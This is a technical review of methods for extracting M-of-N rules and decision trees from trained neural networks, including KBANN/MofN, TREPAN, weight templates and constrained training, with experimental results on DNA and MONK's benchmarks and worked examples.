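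The promoter task is to decide whether a sequence of 57 nucleotides contains a promoter. Each position has one input unit for each of A, G, T and C, which makes 228 inputs. There are only 106 examples, of which 53 are known promoters and 53 come from a piece of viral DNA that doesn't bind RNA polymerase and so presumably contains no promoters. The starting rules, taken from the biological literature, require two binding sites, around 10 and 35 nucleotides before the point where transcription begins, and a third pattern, "conformation", meant to capture the twist of the helix. They also require exact matches to typical sequences. None of the 53 promoters meets these requirements, so the rules classify every example as a non-promoter and are correct on 50% of them.

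The splice-junction task is to classify the centre of a 60-nucleotide sequence as an exon-to-intron boundary, an intron-to-exon boundary or neither. Towell and Shavlik drew 1,000 examples at random from the 3,190 available because they lacked the computing power to use them all. A set of 21 textbook rules is 61% accurate on this task, again mostly because it classifies examples as "neither".

Towell and Shavlik compared MofN with four other methods. SUBSET extracted rules from the same networks. C4.5 learned decision trees from the examples alone and converted them to rules. LINUS gave C4.5 extra inputs showing which conclusions of the starting rules held for each example. EITHER edited the starting rules directly, without a network. Towell and Shavlik took EITHER's promoter results from a thesis by its developer, Dirk Ourston, rather than running it themselves. They had no splice-junction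 results for EITHER because it couldn't handle rules with negation.

The comparison used ten repetitions of tenfold cross-validation. In each repetition, the examples are split into ten parts, and a system learns from nine and is tested on the tenth. This is repeated until each part has been the test set once. Ten repetitions therefore produce 100 trained networks per task.

### Accuracy on new sequences

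On the promoter data, MofN's rules made significantly fewer errors than those of all four competing methods, with at least 99% confidence, and the competing methods had similar error rates. MofN's rules were also about as accurate as the networks they came from. The confidence level is probably somewhat too high, since all ten repetitions reuse the same 106 sequences, but the difference in errors between MofN and the other methods was large.

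The splice-junction results were less favourable to MofN. Its accuracy was statistically indistinguishable from that of C4.5, LINUS and the networks, and only SUBSET was clearly worse. MofN therefore preserved the network's accuracy on both tasks, but on splice junctions C4.5 produced similarly accurate rules without needing a trained network.

### Agreement with the network

Towell and Shavlik also measured fidelity, and they split it according to whether the network had classified the example correctly:

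| Task | Method | Overall fidelity | When the network is right | When the network is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Promoter | SUBSET | 87% | 90% | 24% |
| Promoter | MofN | 99% | 98% | 10% |
| Splice junction | SUBSET | 86% | 87% | 38% |
| Splice junction | MofN | 93% | 95% | 31% |

The 99% overall fidelity listed for MofN on promoters can't be right if the other figures in its row are correct, because overall fidelity is a weighted average of the two figures beside it and can't be higher than both. The SUBSET row implies that the networks misclassified about 4% or 5% of the promoter training examples. At that error rate, MofN's overall fidelity would be about 94%, which is still better than SUBSET's but isn't near-perfect agreement.

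All these figures are for training examples. MofN had used those examples to decide which links to drop and to retrain the thresholds, so fidelity on new sequences may well be lower.

The last column matters most to anyone who hopes to find a network's errors by reading its rules. The promoter task has only two possible answers, so whenever the network is wrong and the rules disagree with it, the rules are right. MofN's promoter rules therefore corrected nine in ten of the network's mistakes. A biologist who studied them would learn what the network had got right about promoters and almost nothing about where it failed. On splice junctions the rules reproduced 31% of the mistakes, which is better but still leaves most of them out. (The promoter figure rests on few cases, since each network made only about four errors on its 95 or so training sequences.)

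Disagreement between the rules and the network might still be a useful warning that the network is wrong. If the network is wrong on 4.5% of promoter examples, the table implies that it is wrong in about two-thirds of the disagreements. For splice junctions, it is wrong in about 30% of the disagreements, compared with about 3% of all examples. But the correct answers for training examples are already known, and Towell and Shavlik didn't report how well such a warning would work on new sequences.

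One would expect high accuracy and low agreement on errors if extraction produces a somewhat different and sometimes better classifier. Zhou's caution about rules that outperform their network applies here.

### What the extracted rules look like

SUBSET produced 322 rules with 1,582 antecedents for promoters and 364 rules with 1,072 antecedents for splice junctions. MofN's sets had fewer rules than the original theories and about as many antecedents. These counts slightly favor MofN because Towell and Shavlik made them before the simplification step, which can split one weighted rule into several. MofN's individual rules were slightly longer than SUBSET's and had more negated conditions.

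The published set has only nine promoter rules, extracted from a network of about 3,000 links. Under the top rule, a sequence is a promoter if it has both binding sites. The other eight rules define the sites, four for each.

One of the rules for the nearer site has an M-of-N form. It requires at least two of C at position −12, A at −11 and T at −7, counting back from the start of transcription. It also rejects any sequence with A or G at −12, anything other than A at −11, or C or G at −7. That leaves C or T at −12, A at −11, and A or T at −7. The two-of-three condition excludes only T-A-A from these combinations, so the rule accepts C-A-T, C-A-A and T-A-T at the three positions. The starting rule accepted only T-A-T, so training kept the original pattern and added the other two.

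Most of the others are harder to read. Five of the eight binding-site rules still contain numerical weights. One of them gives 3.0 points for each match among four nucleotides and 1.8 for each match among two others, and needs more than 10 points. It is satisfied by all four main matches, or by three of them plus at least one of the lesser matches, so it could have been written as two M-of-N rules. In *Symbolic Revision of Theories with M-of-N Rules*, Baffes and Mooney (1993) objected that KBANN's results are called M-of-N rules but "are not strictly M-of-N" because of these weights. Towell and Shavlik called their own rules "somewhat murky", though far clearer than the network, and noted that the rules resemble the weight matrices biologists already use to describe binding sites.

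None of the rules includes conformation, which reveals something about the biology. EITHER also dropped conformation and LINUS seldom used it, so its absence probably reflects the data and not a quirk of MofN.

SUBSET's output also contained M-of-N patterns, but each was spread across several rules. For the printed comparison, Towell and Shavlik reduced SUBSET's output to a small set of rules that had an error rate of about 25% on the training set. Three of those rules are equivalent to one 2-of-3 rule, and another twelve approximate a 3-of-7 rule.

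### The MONK's problems

Nobody knows the correct rules for real data, so extracted rules cannot be checked against them. Towell and Shavlik therefore turned to the MONK's problems, which the UCI Machine Learning Repository describes as the basis of a first international comparison of learning algorithms. The problems use 432 imaginary figures, one for every combination of six features: head shape, body shape, whether the figure smiles, what it holds, jacket colour and whether it wears a tie.

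In the first MONK's problem, a figure is a "monk" if its head and body have the same shape or its jacket is red. Four ordinary rules express this completely. In the second, a figure is a monk if exactly two of six conditions hold: round head, round body, smiling, holding a sword, red jacket, wearing a tie. No single M-of-N rule can express this, because a rule that holds when two conditions are true also holds when three are. Two M-of-N rules can express it when combined as "at least 2 of the six, and not at least 3 of the six". With ordinary rules, each pair of conditions needs its own rule, which must also state that the other four are false, so the concept takes 15 rules with six antecedents each.

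The second problem was hard for most systems in the original comparison. Nine of the 23 systems that tried the first problem classified every figure correctly, but only four of the 25 that tried the second did, even though the second problem had more training examples.

The experiment with MofN measured how easily a system could recover the correct rules from a faulty version. Towell and Shavlik damaged the correct theory by removing conditions, adding irrelevant ones, exchanging right ones for wrong ones, or changing the number of conditions required. They built a KBANN network from each damaged theory, trained it on a small share of the 432 figures and extracted rules with both MofN and SUBSET. If the network and both sets of rules didn't all classify every figure correctly, they started again with a fresh copy of the network and a slightly larger training set. They repeated this procedure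 25 times for each damaged theory.

In all but one of the plotted cases, MofN's rules became perfect with fewer examples than the network needed. MofN recovered the original rules in four of the five versions of the first problem, and added several useless conditions in the fifth. On the second problem, it found the correct rules whenever it learned the concept. SUBSET was erratic. It beat the network on several versions, but on one version of the first problem it never found correct rules, although the network reliably learned the concept from half the population.

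These cases exclude seven of the 15 damaged versions of the second problem, where the network couldn't learn its training examples. This happened when the rules replaced just one necessary condition with an unnecessary one, required exactly four or five conditions to hold, or treated some number "or more" as sufficient. Taken literally, that list covers at least eight versions, so at least one of them must have been learnable. An ordinary network with random starting weights learned the second problem reliably from 47% of the population, so in these seven cases the faulty rules were worse than no rules. Training got stuck in a local minimum, a set of weights that no small change improves. When the network failed, MofN rarely found the concept either.

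KBANN is particularly weak when its starting rules are missing conditions. Shavlik reports that when Towell added superfluous conditions to a set of rules, KBANN outperformed an ordinary network until the rules had grown by 50%. When Towell deleted conditions instead, KBANN lost this advantage after 25% of them were gone.

### Does extraction remove overfitting?

A network overfits when it learns accidental features of its training examples that don't hold for new ones. Towell and Shavlik thought MofN's rules could be more accurate than the network they came from because extraction removes some of these features along with the weak links.

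In Towell and Shavlik's early tests, described in the 1991 paper, the rules were more accurate than the networks on both DNA tasks, with 99% confidence. Towell (1991), in *Symbolic Knowledge and Neural Networks*, called it surprising that the rules were "often more accurate" than the network on unseen examples. Towell and Shavlik then modified the training to reduce overfitting. The networks improved, the rules' accuracy stayed about the same, and the difference was no longer significant on either task. This is the best evidence for the overfitting explanation and close to a direct test of it. It also means that much of the rules' early advantage came from networks that could have been trained better.

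The MONK's results are also consistent with this explanation. Whenever MofN learned the concept and the network didn't, the network had classified all its training examples correctly. Its mistakes on the other figures came from chance correlations carried by weak links, and MofN removes those links. The result may not transfer to other problems, because the MONK's concepts were designed to be short sets of rules, which favors a method that simplifies a network into short rules.

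Towell and Shavlik also pointed out that the gap between training and test accuracy was smaller for MofN's rules than for the networks. This is weaker evidence, because SUBSET's rules also had a small gap but were inaccurate on both sets.

### Does the M-of-N form suit the problem?

Overfitting can't fully explain why MofN beat the symbolic methods on promoters, and Towell and Shavlik suggested two other reasons. First, a network can revise a rule by making very small changes to its weights, whereas a symbolic program has to add or delete whole conditions. Second, promoters have an M-of-N character. A protein can form hydrogen bonds with the DNA at several sites, and the promoter works if enough of the bonds form, whichever ones they are. Any M-of-N rule can be rewritten as ordinary rules, so the advantage had to lie in how easily a program could find the rules rather than in what they could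 express.

A simple calculation by Ortega, in *On the Informativeness of the DNA Promoter Sequences Domain Theory*, strongly supports the second suggestion. Ortega took the original promoter rules, deleted conformation and lowered the number of matches that each binding-site pattern required, with no network and no training:

| Matches required in a pattern of N nucleotides | Accuracy on the 106 sequences |
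|---|---|
| All N | 53.8% |
| N − 1 | 73.6% |
| N − 2 | 93.4% |
| N − 3 | 84.9% |
| N − 4 | 58.5% |

Allowing two mismatches per pattern thus gave 99 correct answers out of 106, or 93.4%. That figure is a ceiling rather than a fair test score, because the best setting was chosen using all 106 answers. When Ortega chose the number of mismatches from 85 training examples and tested it on the other 21, accuracy averaged 92.5%. With ten training examples, it averaged 88.7%. Ortega reports that the more elaborate systems that combined rules with learning scored around 93%. Deleting one condition and learning one whole number therefore gave nearly all of the improvement over the original rules, so small adjustments to thousands of weights can't have been essential.

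Baffes and Mooney tested the rule language more directly by adding thresholds to a symbolic program. They first rewrote EITHER as a faster system, NEITHER, and then made a version that could raise or lower the M in a rule. On promoters, this version was significantly more accurate than the two programs without thresholds. Its accuracy was about the same as KBANN's, though the KBANN figures came from Towell's thesis and were based on different subsets of the data. The new version also trained more than ten times as fast as an ordinary network. *Rerepresenting and Restructuring Domain Theories* found that the nine M-of-N rules in one of the theories it produced would have taken 30 ordinary rules to write out. It was unclear how a program restricted to ordinary rules could have reached that theory from the starting one.

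The promoter results support the language explanation. They also weaken the case for extraction on this task, because a symbolic program that used M-of-N rules did about as well without a network.

The explanation is much weaker as a general claim. MofN had no advantage over C4.5 on splice junctions, although that task also involves matching DNA sequences. Towell and Shavlik warned that their method might be "ideally suited" to sequence analysis and needed testing on a broader range of problems. Shavlik also wrote that the results might well be problem-specific.

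Thirty years later, Beck and colleagues ran a broader test with a program that learns M-of-N rules directly from data. They modified LORD, a recent learner of ordinary "and" rules, and first tried it on an artificial task of detecting whether a hand of four cards contains a pair. For each rank, one of the six possible arrangements of a pair, such as both 1s being in the first two places, appeared only in the test set. An ordinary rule learner finds the five arrangements it has seen and misses the sixth. The M-of-N version learned "at least two of the four cards are 1s", and the same rule for each of the other ranks, so it covered the missing arrangements too. It also reached 93% on the second MONK's problem, far above conventional rule learners.

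On 29 real datasets, however, it lost to the original LORD on 24, tied on three and won on two, with accuracy about 3 percentage points lower on average. These results count against the idea that a preference for M-of-N rules generally makes a learner more accurate, but they don't prove that M-of-N patterns are rare in real data. Ordinary "and" rules are a special case of M-of-N rules, so the larger language can't by itself explain the losses. The program has to search a larger space, and it does so greedily, taking the best single step each time. Beck and colleagues concluded that the algorithm needed a more sophisticated design.

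The card task also shows how the extra freedom can do harm. Besides the correct rules for pairs, the program learned a 4-of-12 rule for hands without a pair. This rule made no errors on the training data, but the only pairs it wrongly matched were the ones held back for the test, so it had fitted the way the data were split. The correct rules ranked higher and overrode it, but on real data there may be no such correct rule. When Beck and colleagues removed the step that loosens rules after they have been built, accuracy rose on many of the real datasets and fell drastically on the card task.

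## TREPAN: M-of-N tests learned only from a network's answers

Unlike Beck and colleagues' program, which learns M-of-N rules from examples with correct answers, TREPAN learns them from examples labelled by a trained network, so its rules describe the network rather than the task. *Extracting Tree-Structured Representations of Trained Networks* (Craven and Shavlik, 1996) presented it as a method for any network, because it never reads weights or activations.

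TREPAN produces a decision tree. Each internal node applies an M-of-N test to the input, the result decides which branch to follow, and the leaf gives the class. A path to a leaf is therefore a rule with M-of-N conditions, such as "2-of-{a, b, c} holds and 3-of-{d, e, f, g} fails".

### Inventing inputs for the network to label

TREPAN first replaces the correct answers in the training set with the network's answers. An ordinary tree learner would have only those examples to work with, and each split leaves fewer of them at each node. In a balanced tree grown from 303 patients, about 19 reach a node four levels down. TREPAN can generate more examples because the network can label any input. It does so whenever the number of training examples reaching a node falls below a threshold, which was 1,000 in the 1996 paper and 10,000 in the main experiments of Craven's thesis. The network acts as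 an oracle, the learning theorists' term for a source that answers queries about the thing to be learned.

The invented inputs should resemble real ones, or the tree will use nodes on cases that never occur. TREPAN estimates each feature's distribution from the training data, by counting values for discrete features and fitting a smooth curve for continuous ones. It then draws each feature's value separately, which ignores any connection between features. If 5% of patients are pregnant and half are men, about one invented patient in 40 will be a pregnant man. The version in Craven's thesis partly corrects this by re-estimating the distributions from the examples that reach a node, if they differ significantly from those higher up the tree.

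A generated input also has to reach the node it is meant for. Suppose the path requires 2-of-{a, b, c}. TREPAN picks one of these literals at random, favouring the more probable ones, and makes it true. It repeats this until two are true, then draws the remaining features as usual. For the opposite branch, it makes two of them false (N − M + 1 in general). The resulting distribution is slightly off. For example, if a and b are each true half the time, both are true in a third of the inputs that satisfy 1-of-{a, b}, but in half of the ones TREPAN generates. To keep the constraints easy to satisfy, TREPAN doesn't use the same feature in two M-of-N tests on one path.

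### Growing the tree

TREPAN next expands the node where it could gain the most fidelity. It scores each node $n$ by

$$f(n) = \text{reach}(n) \times (1 - \text{fidelity}(n)),$$

where reach is the share of inputs that arrive at the node and fidelity is the share of those that the tree already classifies as the network does. A node with a reach of 40% and a fidelity of 90% scores 0.04, so a node with a reach of 10% and a fidelity of 50% goes first, at 0.05. When Craven made TREPAN grow whole levels at a time instead, fidelity was about the same. The main benefit of the best-first order is that the user can stop at any size.

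TREPAN's search for M-of-N tests comes from ID2-of-3, a tree learner that Murphy and Pazzani (1991) described in *Constructive Induction of M-of-N Terms*. The search starts with the single condition that best separates the classes, say a, which it treats as 1-of-{a}. It then tries adding each other condition, either keeping M the same (1-of-{a, b}) or raising it by one (2-of-{a, b}). It keeps the best change and repeats until no change helps. ID2-of-3 ranks tests by information gain, the number of bits by which a test reduces uncertainty about the class.

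TREPAN's 1996 version adjusts information gain for how evenly the test divides the data. The thesis version uses plain information gain, but it keeps the two best candidates at each step instead of one and rejects literals that don't significantly change the split.

M-of-N tests can help a tree learner even without a network. In *ID2-of-3 Results*, a table of accuracies on 13 datasets, ID2-of-3 is more accurate than ID3, the predecessor of C4.5, on 12 of them. The lead is nine percentage points on tic-tac-toe but only a fraction of a point on some others.

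A node becomes a leaf when TREPAN is confident that nearly all inputs reaching it get the same class from the network. If $p_c$ is the true share of the commonest class, the condition is

$$\Pr(p_c < 1 - \varepsilon) < \delta.$$

Craven's thesis turns this into a number of inputs, $z^2(1-\varepsilon)/\varepsilon$, where $z$ is the point that a standard normal variable exceeds with probability $\delta$. With both parameters at 0.05, as in the 1996 experiments, 52 inputs must all get the same class. If even one differs, the node can still be split. The user also sets a maximum number of internal nodes, because a tree that matched the network very closely might be too large to read.

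### Accuracy, fidelity and size

Craven and Shavlik tested TREPAN on four two-class tasks: diagnosing heart disease, recognising promoters (with a larger and harder dataset than MofN's), recognising stretches of DNA that code for proteins, and predicting the party of members of Congress from their votes. The networks had at most one hidden layer, with up to 40 units. C4.5 and ID2-of-3 learned trees directly from the training data for comparison. All the figures are for test examples:

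| Task | Examples | Network accuracy | C4.5 accuracy | ID2-of-3 accuracy | TREPAN accuracy | TREPAN fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart disease | 303 | 84.5% | 71.0% | 74.6% | 81.8% | 94.1% |
| Promoters | 468 | 90.6% | 84.4% | 83.5% | 87.6% | 85.7% |
| Protein coding | 20,000 | 94.1% | 90.3% | 90.9% | 91.4% | 92.4% |
| Voting | 435 | 92.2% | 89.2% | 87.8% | 90.8% | 95.9% |

TREPAN's trees were more accurate than both kinds of directly learned tree on every task, and the differences were significant on all tasks except promoters. M-of-N tests alone can't explain this lead, because ID2-of-3 also uses them and did worse than C4.5 on two of the tasks. Most of the lead presumably comes from the network, which had learned something the tree learners missed and could label thousands of extra inputs for TREPAN to learn from.

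Since each task has only two classes, these figures also determine what share of the network's errors the trees repeat. The trees repeated about 90% on heart disease, 83% on voting, 58% on protein coding and 40% on promoters. MofN's rules repeated 10% of the errors on its promoter task, though that figure was for training examples and a different dataset. TREPAN's trees are therefore more useful for finding a network's faults, at least on the two tasks where fidelity was highest.

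The trees were also small, although the result depends on what one counts. Craven and Shavlik counted internal nodes and "symbols", meaning one for each single-feature test and N for each M-of-N test. C4.5 tests a single feature at each node, so its two counts are the same:

| Task | TREPAN nodes | TREPAN symbols | ID2-of-3 nodes | ID2-of-3 symbols | C4.5 nodes or symbols |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
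| Heart disease | 11.8 | 20.8 | 15.7 | 48.8 | 17.5 |
| Promoters | 9.2 | 23.8 | 12.6 | 47.5 | 11.2 |
| Protein coding | 10.0 | 36.0 | 66.0 | 455.3 | 155.0 |
| Voting | 11.2 | 20.8 | 19.2 | 77.3 | 20.1 |

A tree with few nodes can still be hard to understand. One protein-coding tree in Craven's thesis has only two internal nodes, but they are an 11-of-13 test and a 14-of-28 test on the presence or absence of codons, the three-base sequences in DNA. The 13 conditions include the absence of each of the three stop codons, which mark the end of a protein. Because an M-of-N test gives every condition the same weight, a sequence with two different stop codons can still pass if the other 11 conditions hold, even though a biologist would take a single stop codon as strong evidence against coding.

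M-of-N tests made TREPAN's trees more compact. Craven ran TREPAN with and without them on six classification tasks, and on most, the M-of-N trees reached higher fidelity with the same number of nodes. On the promoters task, an M-of-N tree with a single node matched the network better than much larger trees of single-feature tests.

The thesis also applied TREPAN to two networks that other researchers had built. One controlled elevators in a simulated building, and a tree with four internal nodes chose the same action as the network in about 90% of situations. Most disagreements came when the network rated the two actions almost equally. The other network predicted the exchange rate between the dollar and the German mark. The first test in its tree gave a fidelity of nearly 80%, and further tests hardly improved on that. Outside Craven's work, *Building Credit-Risk Evaluation Expert Systems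 Using Neural Network Rule Extraction* reports that TREPAN and two other extraction methods produced concise and accurate descriptions on three credit-scoring datasets.

### One network described in both ways

Consider a network with six binary inputs, two hidden threshold units and an output unit. Inputs $x_1$, $x_2$ and $x_3$ feed the hidden unit $h_1$, the other three inputs feed $h_2$, and both hidden units feed the output $y$. Every weight is 1 and every threshold is 1.5, so each unit fires when at least two of its inputs are on. Decompositional extraction gives three exact rules:

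- $h_1$ if 2 of {$x_1$, $x_2$, $x_3$}
- $h_2$ if 2 of {$x_4$, $x_5$, $x_6$}
- $y$ if $h_1$ and $h_2$

TREPAN can only observe that the output is on for 16 of the 64 possible inputs. Suppose all 64 are equally likely and the search is greedy and uses information gain. The six inputs are equally good starting points, with a gain of 0.06 bits each, so let the search start with $x_1$. It can then move to 1-of-{$x_1$, $x_2$}, with a gain of 0.12, and to 2-of-{$x_1$, $x_2$, $x_3$}, with 0.31. A fourth literal would lower the gain, so the search stops. The output is always off when this test fails, so that branch ends in a leaf. On the other branch the search finds 2-of-{$x_4$, $x_5$, $x_6$}, which completes the tree:

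- If fewer than 2 of {$x_1$, $x_2$, $x_3$} are on, $y$ is off.
- Otherwise, $y$ is on if 2 of {$x_4$, $x_5$, $x_6$} are on, and off if not.

A tree that tested one input at a time would need 20 internal nodes. Five would check the first group, and three of the resulting branches would each need their own copy of the five nodes that check the second group. Pagallo, in *Learning DNF by Decision Trees*, calls this the replication problem and proposes using more complex tests to solve it.

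The tree and the three rules agree on every input, and the tree's two tests also match the two hidden units. This match does not show that TREPAN has discovered what the hidden units do, as a second network illustrates. In this network, both hidden units receive all six inputs. Unit A has weights 2, 2, 2, 1, 1 and 1, unit B has weights 1, 1, 1, 2, 2 and 2, and both have a threshold of 5.5. The output again turns on only when both hidden units do.

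Unit A fires if $x_1$, $x_2$ and $x_3$ are all on, or if two of them are on and at least two of the other three inputs are on. Unit B follows the same rule with the two groups of three swapped. A and B are both on exactly when each group has at least two inputs on, so the second network gives the same output as the first on all 64 inputs. Given the same random draws, TREPAN returns the same tree for both networks. But A differs from $h_1$ on the 12 inputs that have exactly two of the first group on and fewer than two of the second.

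This matters if someone wants to change the network or predict the effect of a change. Suppose an engineer forces the second hidden unit to stay on and then switches on only $x_1$ and $x_2$. The first network's output comes on, because $h_1$ is on. The second network's output stays off, because A's weighted sum is only 4. The decompositional rules for each network predict its result correctly. The tree can't distinguish the two cases, because it contains no hidden units.

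Even for the first network, TREPAN could have produced a different tree. At the second step of the search, 2-of-{$x_1$, $x_4$} has a gain of 0.115, compared with 0.123 for 1-of-{$x_1$, $x_2$}. With 1,000 sampled inputs, chance could easily reverse that order. The greedy search would then go from 2-of-{$x_1$, $x_4$} to 4-of-{$x_1$, …, $x_6$}, which has a gain of 0.52 because at least four inputs are on whenever $y$ is on. A tree that starts with this test can still reach perfect fidelity with ten more tests on single inputs, but neither hidden unit computes its main condition, a count over all six inputs.

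### Craven's case against working unit by unit

Craven objects to decompositional methods mainly because they restrict which networks can be used. Many require a particular architecture or training procedure, and those for standard networks assume that hidden units behave like threshold units. A researcher can train a network specially to meet these requirements, but it may then learn a different and perhaps less accurate solution. Craven argues that a researcher who explains this special network has "really dodged the issue" if an ordinary network was the best model for the task.

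The other objection is that a decompositional method writes rules for every hidden unit, so its output grows with the network even if the network computes a simple function. The rules for a single unit may also mean little to a reader. The size of TREPAN's description doesn't depend on the number of units, and the user can give up some fidelity for a smaller one. The time TREPAN needs to expand a node grows at most with the square of the sample size and the cube of the number of features, but Craven couldn't guarantee how much work it would take to reach a given level of fidelity.

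Craven tested TREPAN and MofN on the same networks, using a version of MofN for ordinary networks whose training had encouraged the weights to form groups. For networks that assigned stress to letters in English words, fidelity was similar, at 92.1% for TREPAN and 91.5% for MofN, but TREPAN's trees contained 72 feature references on average, compared with 662 in the MofN rules. On the promoter task, both had about 120 references, and TREPAN's fidelity was significantly higher, at 91.7% compared with 89.3%.

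These results strongly favour TREPAN for summarising what a network does. They favour it less clearly for explaining how the network works, because the longer rule sets also describe the hidden units. In the example above, the rules for units A and B are longer than the tree because they include information the tree omits.

TREPAN also depends on its sample of inputs. Suppose that $x_4$, $x_5$ and $x_6$ are on in every training example of the six-input network. TREPAN invents inputs using the frequencies in the training data, so every invented input also has them on. The tree becomes the single test 2-of-{$x_1$, $x_2$, $x_3$}. Its fidelity is 100% on test data of the same kind, but it disagrees with the network on 16 of the 64 possible inputs. The rule for $h_2$ comes from the weights, so it doesn't depend on which inputs are in the data.

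In Craven's experiment on diagnosing faults in telephone lines, TREPAN's fidelity rose from 89% to over 95% when it stopped generating inputs and used only the training examples. Craven's explanation was that many features in this task depend on one another, so drawing them separately had produced misleading inputs. Generating inputs clearly helped on three of the other five tasks.

Craven accepted that some questions are about the hidden units, and noted that TREPAN could be applied to a single unit by treating its activation as the class to predict. For the second network above, this would show that A and $h_1$ differ. But it requires access to the activations and, if they are graded, a cut-off between on and off, so it loses some of TREPAN's generality. Craven also thought that unit-by-unit extraction might work better for KBANN networks, where many units start out with a known meaning.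 Because training often leaves much of such a network as opaque as an ordinary one, Craven suggested combining the two approaches.

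## Making the weights equal: templates, constrained training and three-valued weights

A threshold unit with binary inputs is exactly an M-of-N rule when its weights are all $w$, $-w$ or 0, but ordinary training doesn't produce such weights. MofN's clustering reduces the number of different weights, but it can still leave a unit with several. Other researchers have gone further, either by rounding a trained network's weights or by changing the training so that the weights come out equal.

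Craven's objection to specially trained networks applies only to the second approach. Someone who rounds the weights of a finished network can still claim to explain that network if the rounded units behave like the originals.

### Fitting a template to a trained unit

*Template-Based Algorithms for Connectionist Rule Extraction* (Alexander and Mozer, 1994) introduced weight templates, regions of weight space that correspond to particular symbolic expressions. Each template has adjustable parameters, and extraction finds the template and parameter values that best match a unit's weights.

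A template for M-of-N rules needs only the weights $p$, 0 and $-p$, where $p$ is a scale factor. For example, the template $(p, p, -p, 0, 0)$ represents rules about $x_1$, $x_2$ and "not $x_3$". Doubling both $p$ and the threshold doesn't change the rule, so $p$ can be whatever value best fits the trained weights. The threshold determines M. If the inputs are 0 or 1 and $q$ of the weights are negative, the natural threshold is $p(M - q - \tfrac12)$, halfway between the weighted sums for M − 1 and M true literals.

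A unit with 20 inputs has about 3.5 billion templates of this kind, because each weight can be positive, negative or zero. Alexander and Mozer showed that a suitable representation makes it possible to find the best match efficiently, and for a single M-of-N rule it is easy to see why. Suppose the match is judged by the sum of squared differences between the trained weights and the template. If the template has N nonzero weights, they should go to the N links with the largest trained weights (by size), with the same signs, and the best $p$ is the average size of those N weights. The squared error is then

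$$\sum_i w_i^2 - \frac{S_N^2}{N},$$

where $S_N$ is the sum of the N largest sizes. The program therefore has to compare only 20 templates, one for each N, and choose the one with the largest $S_N^2/N$.

Take a unit with weights 2.1, 1.9, −2.0, 0.3 and −0.2. For N from 1 to 5, $S_N^2/N$ is 4.4, 8.4, 12.0, 9.9 and 8.5. The value is largest at N = 3, so the best template has three nonzero weights. Its scale factor is 2 and its squared error is 0.15. If the unit's threshold is 1, which is the template threshold for M = 2, the rule is 2-of-{$x_1$, $x_2$, not $x_3$}, and it agrees with the unit on all 32 inputs.

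If the threshold is raised to 1.95, the weights fit the template just as well, and M = 2 is still the closest choice, since the template threshold for M = 3 is 3. But the rule is now wrong on four of the 32 inputs. One of them has $x_2$ and $x_5$ on and the rest off, so two of the rule's literals are true, but the weighted sum is 1.7, below the threshold. A close match between weights therefore doesn't guarantee high fidelity, so a template method should also check how far the threshold is from the template's.

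This kind of fitting needs no training examples and doesn't retrain the thresholds, so the network stays unchanged and the rules can be compared with it. An earlier method, the "connectionist scientist game" that McMillan, Mozer and Smolensky described in 1991, does change the network. A program extracts rules from a partly trained network, puts them back into the network as hypotheses and continues training. It repeats this cycle until the rules describe the task well enough, by which time earlier rules have helped to shape the network.

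### Training with weights of −1 and 1

Setiono made the weights equal during training. Every input is −1 or 1, and the network passes each weight between an input and a hidden unit through the hyperbolic tangent, an S-shaped function that runs from −1 to 1. Training can still adjust the underlying weights smoothly, but once they are large, the weights the hidden unit receives are effectively −1 or 1. For example, an underlying weight of 3 acts as 0.995 and one of 5 as 0.9999.

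With such weights, a hidden unit with $k$ of its $N$ literals true receives a sum of $2k-N$. Without a bias, its activation is $\tanh(2k-N)$, which depends only on $k$. A unit with five inputs therefore has only six possible activations, and every cut-off between two of them is equivalent to the rule "at least M of these five literals are true" for some M. For example, an activation above 0.9 means that at least four literals are true, since three give 0.76 and four give 0.995.

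Making the weights equal avoids part of the problem of binarisation. The hidden unit still has graded activations, but a cut-off at any activation level gives an exact M-of-N rule over the inputs. Errors can still arise at the next step if the output unit responds to differences between activations on the same side of the cut-off.

The effective weights don't have to reach exactly 1. Neighbouring counts give sums that differ by 2, so a threshold halfway between them leaves a margin of 1 on each side. With 20 inputs, the rule remains exact if every effective weight exceeds 0.95 in size, which requires underlying weights above about 1.83.

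Setiono tested the method on several widely used datasets and reported that the rules were simple and accurate, even for datasets with thousands of examples and many attributes. One drawback is that the method accepts only two-valued inputs, so measurements such as age or blood pressure must first be cut into ranges. Setiono, Azcarraga and Hayashi (2014), in *MofN rule extraction from neural networks trained with augmented discretized input*, instead gave networks these ranges as additional inputs. They found that this can improve accuracy when each class occupies its own box-shaped regions of the data, because the network can draw accurate boundaries more easily. The counting argument covers only the two-valued inputs in such a network.

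*Łukasiewicz Neural Networks Extended* describes a current version of constrained training, in which the weights "crystallise" to −1, 0 or 1. Each unit adds its inputs and bias, then limits the result to between 0 and 1. This lets the units compute the "and" and "or" of Łukasiewicz logic, where a statement can be partly true. The paper compares three ways of getting whole-number weights. The most reliable was straight-through estimation, which computes the network's output with rounded weights but applies each update to unrounded copies. This method produced whole-number weights in every run on six benchmarks and had the best accuracy overall. A penalty that pulls weights towards whole numbers also worked consistently, but collapsed on datasets with dense features.

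On the third MONK's problem, training with a second-order optimiser recovered the formula "not (body shape or jacket colour)", which was 97.2% accurate. The paper describes this as capturing the true rule, which is that a figure is a monk if its jacket isn't blue and its body isn't octagonal, or if it has a green jacket and holds a sword. If the formula's two variables stand for an octagonal body and a blue jacket, however, it omits the second condition. That condition adds 12 of the 432 figures, which account for the whole 2.8% error.

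M-of-N rules would be useful in this framework too. Its basic result translates a unit with weights of −1 and 1 only if the unit is an "and" or an "or" of its literals. A unit that adds three binary inputs and subtracts 1 is neither, because it computes 2-of-3. The paper's procedure for such units would split it into something like "($x_1$ and $x_2$) or $x_3$", which is wrong when only $x_3$ is on. So even a unit with ideal weights can look inexact because the rule language can't express "at least M of N".

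### Three-valued weights and confidence rules

Tran and Garcez (2014), in *Low-cost Representation for Restricted Boltzmann Machines*, rounded weights after training, initially to save memory. A restricted Boltzmann machine is a network with one layer of visible units, which hold the data, and one layer of hidden units. Two-way links connect units in different layers, but not units in the same layer. The units turn on at random. Given the visible units, each hidden unit turns on with a probability equal to the logistic function of its weighted sum plus a bias. Other programs can use these probabilities as features of the data. Several of these machines can be stacked to form a deep belief network.

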